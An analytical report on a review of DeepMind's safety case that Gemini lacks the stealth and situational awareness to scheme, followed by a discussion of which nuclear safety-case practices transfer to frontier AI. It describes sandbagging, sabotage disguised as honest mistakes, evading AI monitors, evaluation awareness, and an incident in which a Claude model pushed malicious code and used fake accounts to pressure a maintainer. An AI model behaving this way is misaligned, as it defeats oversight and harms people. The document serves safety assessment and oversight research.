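The six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the project for three months, or roughly four person-months combined. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. The review team knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluations, but some had never worked on a safety case. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop Assurance 2.0, the method the team used, so the review is not an independent trial of that method.

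The reviewers first read the paper separately and listed their doubts. The combined lists already contained many of the main problems, and the reviewers spent much of the next six weeks developing these points. With closer contact, they could have rejected the document early and asked for the missing information, as an ONR inspector can. Instead, they had to reconstruct much of that information themselves.

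### Purpose, scope and setting

The reviewers first asked what decision the safety case was meant to support, and could not find a clear answer. DeepMind cited the safety case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public summary of the model, but described its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its safety framework.

The main claim was also too broad. In the diagram of the argument, DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text mostly covered harm through scheming, and the abstract used the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". Someone who read only the diagram could think that DeepMind had also ruled out harm from human misuse or honest mistakes.

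DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, DeepMind described it as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers could not judge the claim without a threshold, so they set one at losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They based it on New York's RAISE Act and British government guidance on security risks.

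DeepMind was equally unclear about which system it was describing. "Internal deployment" could mean use by DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Chrome and Search. The reviewers drew up their own model of the system with eleven components, including the language model, its memory, its tools, the safety monitors and the people who approve its work. Barrett and colleagues say DeepMind's tests covered only the language model, which is slightly unfair because the situational awareness tests ran the model as an agent on a computer with files it could change. But the tests did not include Google's real monitors and approvers, or memory that accumulates over many sessions.

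DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successors within four months. The reviewers wanted measurable conditions for when it would no longer hold, especially because developers are deliberately improving some of the abilities involved. A model that can plan and is aware of its surroundings is more useful as well as more dangerous.

### Other routes to severe harm

The team then worked out for itself how an AI model inside Google could cause severe harm, to check whether the two abilities DeepMind had identified were necessary for such harm.

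| Route to harm | Example | Are the two abilities needed? | Reviewers' view of plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A misaligned model weakens safety systems, and a later model exploits the gaps | It changes a code scanner to skip certain files | Awareness probably; stealth generally not | Low to moderate, but rising |
| Staff rely on AI too much and stop understanding its work | AI writes most new software while human checks shrink | Neither | High without strong oversight |
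| A misaligned model attacks directly | It combines harmless-looking actions to take control of servers | Some of both, but its surroundings can supply part | Low to medium-high, depending on the target |
| An employee accidentally gives the model too much power | A test environment has real passwords and open internet access | Helpful but not necessary | Moderate without extra protection |

The second and fourth routes do not require scheming, so they count against DeepMind's broad claim but not against a narrower one about scheming. The first route challenges the argument more seriously. The reviewers think a misaligned model could slip weaknesses into safety code without much stealth, because it would produce more code than people could reliably check. They based their plausibility ratings on discussion within the team, so the ratings are informed opinions, not measurements.

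The team used these routes to judge criticality, meaning how rigorous the safety case needed to be. Using an approach from car safety, they considered how severe the harm could be, how many people or systems were exposed, and whether anyone could control the harm once it began. The possible harm was very severe, exposure was substantial even if only DeepMind used the model, and control was uncertain because scheming is covert by definition. In established industries, a system like that would need a hazard log, numerical risk targets and independent assessment. DeepMind published none of these with its paper.

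### Gaps in the logic

Two reviewers each checked one branch of the argument for defeaters, then criticised each other's work. The review lists 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already identified. For example, DeepMind acknowledged that a model could act too fast for human overseers, and that commercial pressure could weaken oversight. This openness made the review easier. But DeepMind did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable, so the safety case was incomplete under Assurance 2.0.

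Some of the cited sources did not fully support the claims DeepMind cited them for. DeepMind cited two papers for its claim that experts agree severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. According to the reviewers, the papers show that awareness matters for deliberate deception but do not establish a minimum level. One of the papers also discusses failures that need no awareness, such as a model exploiting a flaw in how its trainers score it.

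The reviewers also recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities, not just one. DeepMind's logic is valid if severe harm requires both, but the reviewers thought one might be enough. For example, a stealthy model with no awareness could get the information it needs from its instructions.

Another good reason to want both results is that they are less likely to both be wrong than either is alone. Suppose the stealth result and the awareness result each have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is only 4 per cent. But sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests, could spoil both results at once. If sandbagging accounts for half of each 20 per cent, the chance that both are wrong rises to about 11 per cent.

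### Whether accidents rebut a claim about sabotage

DeepMind required top human-level stealth because it assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers answered mainly with two accidents, neither of which required covert skill. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

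The Knight Capital loss is less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike meets it.

DeepMind could reply that nobody intended these accidents. Companies make huge numbers of software changes and very few end in disaster, so an accident does not show that a saboteur could cause one at will. A saboteur also has to avoid being shut down after a failed attempt. Suppose overseers miss 1 harmful change in 1,000. A model that they shut down after its first failure has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. If every failure looks like an honest mistake, the model can keep trying, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts is 63 per cent.

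The best answer on the reviewers' behalf is that code review mostly examines the change, not the motive behind it. If an honest mistake can get through, the same mistake made deliberately can too, and a saboteur can choose the most damaging flaw and the worst moment. Disguising sabotage as a mistake takes some stealth, but perhaps much less than the most skilled humans have, since people expect AI models to make mistakes.

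The broad wording of DeepMind's main claim also helps the reviewers. They understood that DeepMind had chosen it on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to that assumption. It is weaker evidence against a claim limited to scheming, because it casts doubt on how much stealth a model would need but does not show that a model could do without it.

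A better example appears only in the review's appendix. A trader at the French bank Société Générale deliberately hid unauthorised bets that cost about €4.9 billion in 2008. The loss was well above the threshold, though he did not set out to ruin the bank. DeepMind would have to argue that he was exceptionally stealthy or that Google's oversight is much better than the bank's was.

### How much the tests showed

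The reviewers next applied the idea behind Assurance 2.0's confirmation measure to the test results, but gave their answers in words.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| The model does worse than people on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
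| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

So the evidence moderately supported narrow claims about what the model did in the tests, but weakly supported claims about what it could do in deployment.

One reason is that nine of the eleven awareness tests check much the same thing, whether the model notices that it has to change a settings file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model could also fail these tests because it is bad at using tools or gives up too early. Among the stealth tests, the reviewers thought that covering tracks and evading a monitor provided real evidence. They were less sure about the others, and their account is inconsistent. One appendix treats two of the tests as nearly uninformative, while another counts the same two as weak evidence against DeepMind.

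The two people who weighed the evidence found that the exercise made them examine it from different angles, but the results were "not directly useful". They recommend the exercise only if time permits. They left numbers out of their main findings because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

Sandbagging shows how difficult those probabilities are to estimate. Suppose a model without the dangerous ability fails a test 95 per cent of the time, and a model with it fails only 10 per cent of the time when it tries. The harmless model is then 9.5 times as likely to fail. If the dangerous model deliberately fails half the time, its overall failure rate is 55 per cent and the ratio drops to about 1.7. Nobody knows how often a dangerous model would deliberately fail, and that figure affects the result more than almost any other in the calculation.

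### The three counter-cases

Finally, the reviewers built three counter-cases. In the first, which concerns reliance on tests, they object that DeepMind did not rule out sandbagging, look inside the model for hidden abilities, or explain why behavioural tests alone were enough. These are strong points, but in their summary the reviewers also criticise the absence of "a proof" that the model was not sandbagging, which nobody could currently provide. It would be more realistic to ask for evidence that DeepMind had tried hard to bring out hidden abilities.

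The second counter-case is about human oversight. DeepMind did not say who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut it down. DeepMind's argument also depends on people noticing what the model is doing, but the reviewers cited DeepMind's own decision test, in which models swayed people's choices without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time.

In the third counter-case, the reviewers argue that testing a model is not enough without assurance about the organisation. For instance, test results for one version may not apply after an update, and a model used inside the company might be able to tamper with the software that tests it. ONR requires both production excellence and independent checks for similar reasons.

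### What the reviewers want from developers

Most of their recommendations would save the next team from having to guess. Developers should provide:

- the decision that the safety case supports, and the exact model version and setting it covers
- a structured argument that identifies its weakest parts
- a hazard log, risk targets and an analysis of possible routes to harm
- the full design of each test, including the prompts, tools, thresholds and any measures against sandbagging
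- the changes that would make the safety case invalid
- sample records of the model's behaviour and, ideally, enough access for reviewers to run tests themselves

If some of the evidence is secret, the developer should say that it exists, explain its role and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. The reviewers also want the safety case to name the company as its author, because the company is responsible for the decision and individual employees may find criticism uncomfortable.

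The reviewers advise other review teams to form their own opinion before reading the developer's, much as Dallas advises nuclear inspectors. They also advise team members to analyse the possible routes to harm and the weight of the evidence individually before discussing them.

### A research paper or a deployment decision

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, while accepting that DeepMind may have meant it as research. Several of their criticisms depend on that choice, including the lack of a hazard log and numerical risk targets, which few research papers contain. Other criticisms, such as undefined terms, sources that do not support a claim, and eleven tests that amount to about three, would be fair in either case.

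DeepMind's later documents partly justify the tougher standard. In November 2025, DeepMind still called this approach exploratory and did not tie the results to explicit criteria for accepting risk. But when outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances, DeepMind's experts judged severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked stealth and situational awareness. So the tests already supported a conclusion about a released model.

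They may matter more under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the review. A model with enough stealth and awareness to undermine human control now reaches a "tracked" level, which triggers periodic risk assessments that also cover high-risk uses inside the company. DeepMind requires a full safety case only at higher, "critical" levels. A model that reaches neither kind of level counts as acceptable to deploy, so a wrong result on these abilities could mean nobody does the further assessment.

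### How later Gemini models scored

By the time the review appeared, a newer model had done much better on some of the awareness tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, reports that the model succeeded almost 100 per cent of the time on three tests that no earlier model had solved consistently, including the one with the limit on output length. Its results on the other awareness tests were inconsistent, and its stealth was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's, so DeepMind judged it to be still below the alert threshold.

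This supports the reviewers' concern about how long such a safety case stays valid. About nine months after DeepMind published the argument, one of its two branches had become noticeably weaker. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which followed in October, includes a section on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were misaligned.

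DeepMind has also begun to test whether its models would scheme, a question the safety case left aside. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code, with opportunities to misbehave. The models did not scheme unprompted in a real internal setting. Some schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt gave them a hidden goal or explicitly encouraged them to act as agents. The models rarely showed signs of recognising the tests, which makes sandbagging a less likely explanation for the good results.

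## Which features transfer to frontier AI

Much of the older guidance is about how people write and judge arguments, and that part should work for AI with few changes. Other parts assume that engineers understand how a system works and that it fails only by accident. Both assumptions are doubtful for frontier models, because nobody can fully explain how these models reach their answers, and they may behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

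The last column of the table is a judgement on each feature.

| Feature | What it depends on | Whether frontier AI has it | Does it transfer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short principles above detailed guides | Agreement on outcomes, even while methods change | Mostly, for the most severe harms | As it is |
| Guidance addressed to assessors | Independent assessors who can see the evidence | A few, usually on terms the company sets | With changes |
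| Qualities of a good case | A written argument with evidence | Yes, in some companies' risk reports | As they are, though completeness is hard to judge |
| Clause allowing alternatives | A stated outcome for comparing methods | Only if the guidance states one | As it is |
| Graded approach | A rough measure of the hazard before the assessment | Capability tests, which a model may fail on purpose | With changes |
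| Hold points and periodic review | Stages where work can stop, and a system that changes slowly | The stages exist, but new models arrive within months | With changes |
| Relevant good practice | Methods with a record of working | For security and software engineering, but rarely for alignment | In part |
| Independent barriers | Barriers that fail for different reasons | Doubtful when one AI model monitors another | With changes |
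| Numerical risk levels | Credible estimates of the risk | Not for catastrophes | Not yet |
| Legal duty behind the guidance | A law that makes the developer show the system is safe | Some duties to publish and report, but rarely to convince a regulator first | Not yet |

### How far the comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the nuclear domain to draw lessons for AI. Authors who write about domestic safety regulation are quite optimistic about adapting proven methods. But many authors point out that AI is intangible software, that it develops much faster than nuclear technology, that private companies lead the work, and that there is no global consensus on the risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when a policy does not transfer, because we can learn from finding out why.

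Some AI safety researchers think safety engineering is the wrong model. Aircraft engineers mostly manage complicated systems whose parts they understand. An AI agent may be a fairly simple arrangement around one part that nobody understands, and that part, or the person using it, may be working against the safeguards. On this view, making AI safe is more like catching a dishonest employee. The objection is strong against any feature that treats failures as accidents, such as multiplying the failure rates of separate barriers, but matters much less for a principle about who owns the safety case.

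Bloomfield and Rushby identify which steps of the traditional safety process are hard to apply to AI. Engineers traditionally define the system's surroundings and purpose, look for hazards, and write safety requirements to address them. They then specify how the system will work, verify the finished product, and assemble the safety case. Machine learning makes specification and verification difficult because engineers lack detailed knowledge of how the trained system works. For a general-purpose model, the first step is also difficult because the developer does not know what customers will use it for.

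In aviation, the American regulator avoids the second problem by certifying aircraft, engines and propellers, and assessing software only as part of a particular aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building AI applications have to do much of the early safety work, and that developers should study representative uses as well as the worst ones. An assessor could apply the same approach now by refusing to consider a safety case for a model until the developer names a use.

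### Principles, assessors and qualities

A principle such as "the developer should be able to stop the model at any time" could outlast many generations of models, while a guide to testing them might be out of date within a year. Keeping the two in separate layers lets a regulator replace the guide without reopening the principle. Feakins and colleagues object on related grounds to Clymer and colleagues' proposal to turn AI safety case arguments into hard standards. They say safety cases have to change with the system. They are probably right about whole arguments, but a regulator can still make individual requirements hard standards, such as a deadline for reporting incidents.

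For AI, guidance for assessors should also tell them to state what evidence they could not see and how it might change their conclusion. ONR's inspectors can insist on seeing a calculation, but an outside reviewer of an AI company may get a redacted report. Some of the works Hatz reviewed suggest dividing assessments between private auditors, who would cover governance and security under public oversight, and a public body, which would evaluate the models where safety is most at stake.

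ONR's nine qualities of a good safety case need little rewording for frontier AI. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) already has headings for the adequacy of information and for analytical rigour, which overlap with some of these qualities. Applying the qualities would also catch real mistakes. For example, Feakins and colleagues found that one published template supported the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two.

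Completeness is the hardest quality to judge because there is no agreed list of hazards. Feakins and colleagues ask, for instance, whether a model with the wrong goal is a hazard from the start or only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage. Until such a list exists, an assessor can check completeness only against the developer's stated scope.

The clause allowing alternatives may be more valuable for AI than for reactors, because AI methods change so quickly. Suppose the guidance calls for developers to monitor a model's written reasoning, and a company then builds a model that reasons without writing anything down. The company could propose another way to detect harmful plans, but an assessor would have nothing to judge it against unless the guidance also states the intended outcome, which is to catch harmful plans before the model acts on them.

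### Whether safety cases distort thinking

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to making safety cases the main thing companies publish. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that writing one has "bad epistemic effects" because it puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe. He thinks these effects are worse in AI because a company that could not make a good safety case would very likely proceed anyway.

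Greenblatt would prefer a risk report that collects the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with staff. Outside experts with no financial conflict of interest would review it and say whether the redactions hide anything important. He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof. But he expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones, and doubts that the criticism "this safety case was poorly done" would make anyone act.

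Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt is really criticising the AI versions. This only partly answers him, because it describes how people should write safety cases, and the team that wrote the Nimrod safety case had the same advice available. Clymer and colleagues propose a separate "risk case" written by outside experts. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, whose inventors meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason to avoid the name, but it does not show that a structured argument against the system is useless.

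Risk reports and safety cases are converging in practice. Anthropic calls its August 2026 document a risk report, but the section on misalignment consists mainly of eight numbered claims with supporting arguments, much like a safety case. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Greenblatt suggests that a company could put a safety case inside its risk report and have reviewers criticise it there. That seems the best arrangement while companies decide for themselves whether to go ahead. The safety case itself is more useful to a regulator that can refuse permission, because the work then stops if the argument fails.

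### Matching depth and timing to the hazard

AI developers already use a kind of graded approach, promising stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability level. Feakins and colleagues compare these capability levels with the safety integrity levels used for industrial equipment and cars. Engineers assess the risk to set an integrity level, and each level has a target for reducing that risk. Industry standards usually support the integrity levels, while each AI company writes its own capability levels.

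The other difference is that a capability level depends on test results the model can influence, whereas an inspector can simply weigh plutonium. A model that deliberately fails a test would get the light assessment meant for a harmless one. The safest change is to let other facts raise the level too, such as the computing power used in training and the access the model will have.

Bloomfield and Rushby would also grade the decision itself by how much harm could happen before anyone noticed it was wrong, and by whether anyone could then reverse it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but not one that the public has downloaded, so releasing a model for download needs stronger evidence than hosting the same model.

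Hold points transfer well if they start early enough. Feakins and colleagues say that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test aircraft didn't crash. One such decision for AI is whether to leave information about weapons out of the training data. A developer can easily consider this before training, but afterwards it mostly has to rely on filters and further training. The ONR draft similarly gives designs that eliminate a hazard priority over ones that control it.

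Sensible hold points would therefore come before a large training run, before staff start using the model and before its release. Feakins and colleagues worry that a separate safety case for each stage would split up a process that should be treated as a whole. ONR addresses this by having a valid safety case at every stage that takes account of the stages before and after it, and AI developers could do the same.

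Periodic review needs a bigger change, because the ten-year nuclear cycle is far too slow for AI. Anthropic released Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 between mid-July and mid-November 2026, a rate of about 120 models in ten years. Reviews should instead be triggered by events such as a new version, a new tool, a serious incident or a new way to attack the model. A maximum gap of a few months between reviews could catch anything else.

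Developers could save work by assessing only what has changed since the last version, but small changes add up. If a company allows the rate of harmful actions to rise by up to 5 per cent with each version, the rate could rise by about 80 per cent over twelve versions. Developers should instead compare each new version with the last one that had a full assessment.

Bloomfield and Rushby want software to help update assurance cases more often, though they said in 2024 that some of the tools were immature. Software could repeat the tests and mark claims that no longer have support, but a person would still have to decide whether the argument holds.

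### Which practices are good enough to cite

Assessors can already ask for good practice in ordinary engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby list basic quality procedures and configuration management, which means tracking exactly which version is under discussion, as minimum conditions for trusting any system. Configuration management would have helped the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case, who had to work out for themselves which system it covered.

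Guidance on alignment has much less to cite. According to Feakins and colleagues, engineers in other industries can derive specific safety requirements from established regulations and standards, which frontier AI lacks. An assessor could look at what several companies do, but a common practice may not have been shown to work. Guidance should probably call such methods provisional and give the evidence and a review date for each. Otherwise an early experiment could become a requirement, as Fingleton says happened with some nuclear practices.

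### Barriers against something that looks for gaps

Defence in depth works best when the barriers fail for different reasons. AI companies often use one model to monitor another, and the two may share training data, methods and blind spots. The monitored model may also look for actions that the monitor misses. A monitor that misses 1 per cent of harmful actions will stop 99 per cent of a model's random mistakes, but it will stop none of the harmful actions of a model that can tell which ones get through and chooses only those.

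Monitoring is also getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report that many of the properties that help monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding the AI with "guards", simpler systems that check its behaviour and that engineers can verify much more thoroughly. Guards suit tasks where checking the work is easier than doing it. For example, a guard can reliably stop an agent from opening a forbidden network connection, but not detect a deliberate flaw in 10,000 lines of new code.

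In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards or defence in depth in the company and national frameworks they examined. That criticism is now partly out of date, since Anthropic's August report covers monitoring, sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach) and other ways to block actions. An assessor should give most credit to barriers that would still work if the model were trying to get past them.

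### Why risk levels have to wait

A government could choose a numerical risk level for AI now, but assessors would have no credible estimate to compare with it, because nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe the way analysts calculate the chance of a reactor accident. Bloomfield and Rushby describe choosing a risk level as a social and political decision, and trace Britain's approach to a public inquiry into nuclear safety. They add that people have been judged 100 times less willing to tolerate deaths caused by self-driving cars than deaths caused by human drivers.

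The ALARP test has the same problem, because it works only if the severity of the harm is finite. It lets a developer stop when further measures would be grossly disproportionate, but no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. Feakins and colleagues note that any chance of an existential catastrophe seems to make the severity infinite, and they suggest that ALARP helps in this case.

Whether a safeguard is worth its cost depends on a probability that nobody knows. Suppose it removes a 1 in a million chance that a model kills all 8 billion people. It then prevents an average of 8,000 deaths, a benefit of £16 billion if preventing each death is valued at an illustrative £2 million. If the chance was 1 in a billion, the benefit is £16 million. A developer could justify almost any spending decision by choosing between those two probabilities.

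Numbers are still useful for things people can measure, such as how often a monitor misses a planted attack. A regulator could use these figures as ONR uses its risk indicators, to decide where to look, without treating them as proof that the whole system is safe.

### What a legal duty would add

ONR can write "must" because a law backs it. Without a similar law, most AI guidance would have to use "should", and an assessor whose questions went unanswered could do little about it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but an inspector should be able to report a problem without a company's permission.

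Existing laws offer a partial substitute. California requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and Buhl and colleagues suggest that a developer could use a safety case to explain how it followed the more subjective parts. Some of the works Hatz reviewed also look to nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for an accident and requires insurance. Under a similar law for AI, an insurer might ask for a safety case even if no regulator did. Neither substitute lets anyone withhold permission, so drafters of AI guidance should not copy the word "must" from nuclear guidance until a law supports it.

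### When a model recognises a test

Most evidence about a frontier model comes from tests, and models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This figure does not measure how often the model acted on that possibility, so it does not show how many results were misleading.

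Anthropic's own measure is closer to what an assessor needs. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But as cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company offers little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Ideally, a model would behave the same whether or not it suspects a test, which cheema calls "evaluation invariance".

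The opposite mistake is to excuse bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was real. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a cyber security test in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attack caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people.

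Newer Claude models attacked less often in these replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop. An assessor could not tell which explanation is right from the attack rate alone.

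### An illustrative principle on test evidence

The principle below is an illustration, and no regulator has published it. The code, statement and explanation follow the format of ONR's draft principles, and the symptoms of failure follow ONR's guide to safety cases.

> **TE.1 – Evidence from tests.** The safety case should show that test results will hold in use, including when the system does not suspect a test. Developers should test the version they intend to use, with the same tools, memory and safeguards. They should measure how often the model suspects a test and how much this changes its behaviour. If they cannot measure the effect, they should give little weight to good behaviour in tests that the model suspected. Harmful behaviour counts against the system even if the model thought the situation was simulated. Developers may support the claim in another way if they show an equivalent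 safety outcome. Symptoms of failure include reporting how often the model suspected a test but not the effect on the results, looking for suspicion only in what the model wrote, dismissing a harmful action because the model called its target simulated, and giving the model in use access that the tested model did not have.

Järviniemi and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

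Suppose a developer claims that its model misuses a password in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, and reports 4,600 tests without a failure. By the zero-failure calculation, that is enough for 99 per cent confidence in the claim. Under TE.1, the assessor would first ask how many of those tasks the model suspected were tests. The table shows the effect of discarding all the suspected ones, using the two percentages reported for Mythos 5.2.

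| Share of tests discarded | Tests left | Claim supported at 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4,600 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| 43% | 2,622 | Fewer than 1 in 570 |
| 96% | 184 | Fewer than 1 in 40 |

Discarding 96 per cent of the tests is deliberately strict, since a model may consider that it is being tested and still behave normally. But to have 4,600 tests left, the developer would need to run 115,000, and those 4,600 might be unusual tasks that are weak evidence of how the model behaves on the rest.

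The assessor would learn more by asking these questions:

- When the developer ran the same tasks with and without signs of a test, did the model behave differently?
- Did the developer look for suspicion inside the model as well as in its written reasoning?
- Do the test results match what monitors have found in real use?
- If the results are wrong, what else would stop the model from misusing a password?

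The first question addresses the gap that cheema found in Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.2. Tests set in a company's real work, such as the coding tasks that Krakovna and colleagues gave to Gemini models, can help answer the third question. If the developer has no good answer to the first three, the assessor could still accept the model for work in which it has no access to passwords. The safety case would then depend on the access controls, which engineers know how to check.
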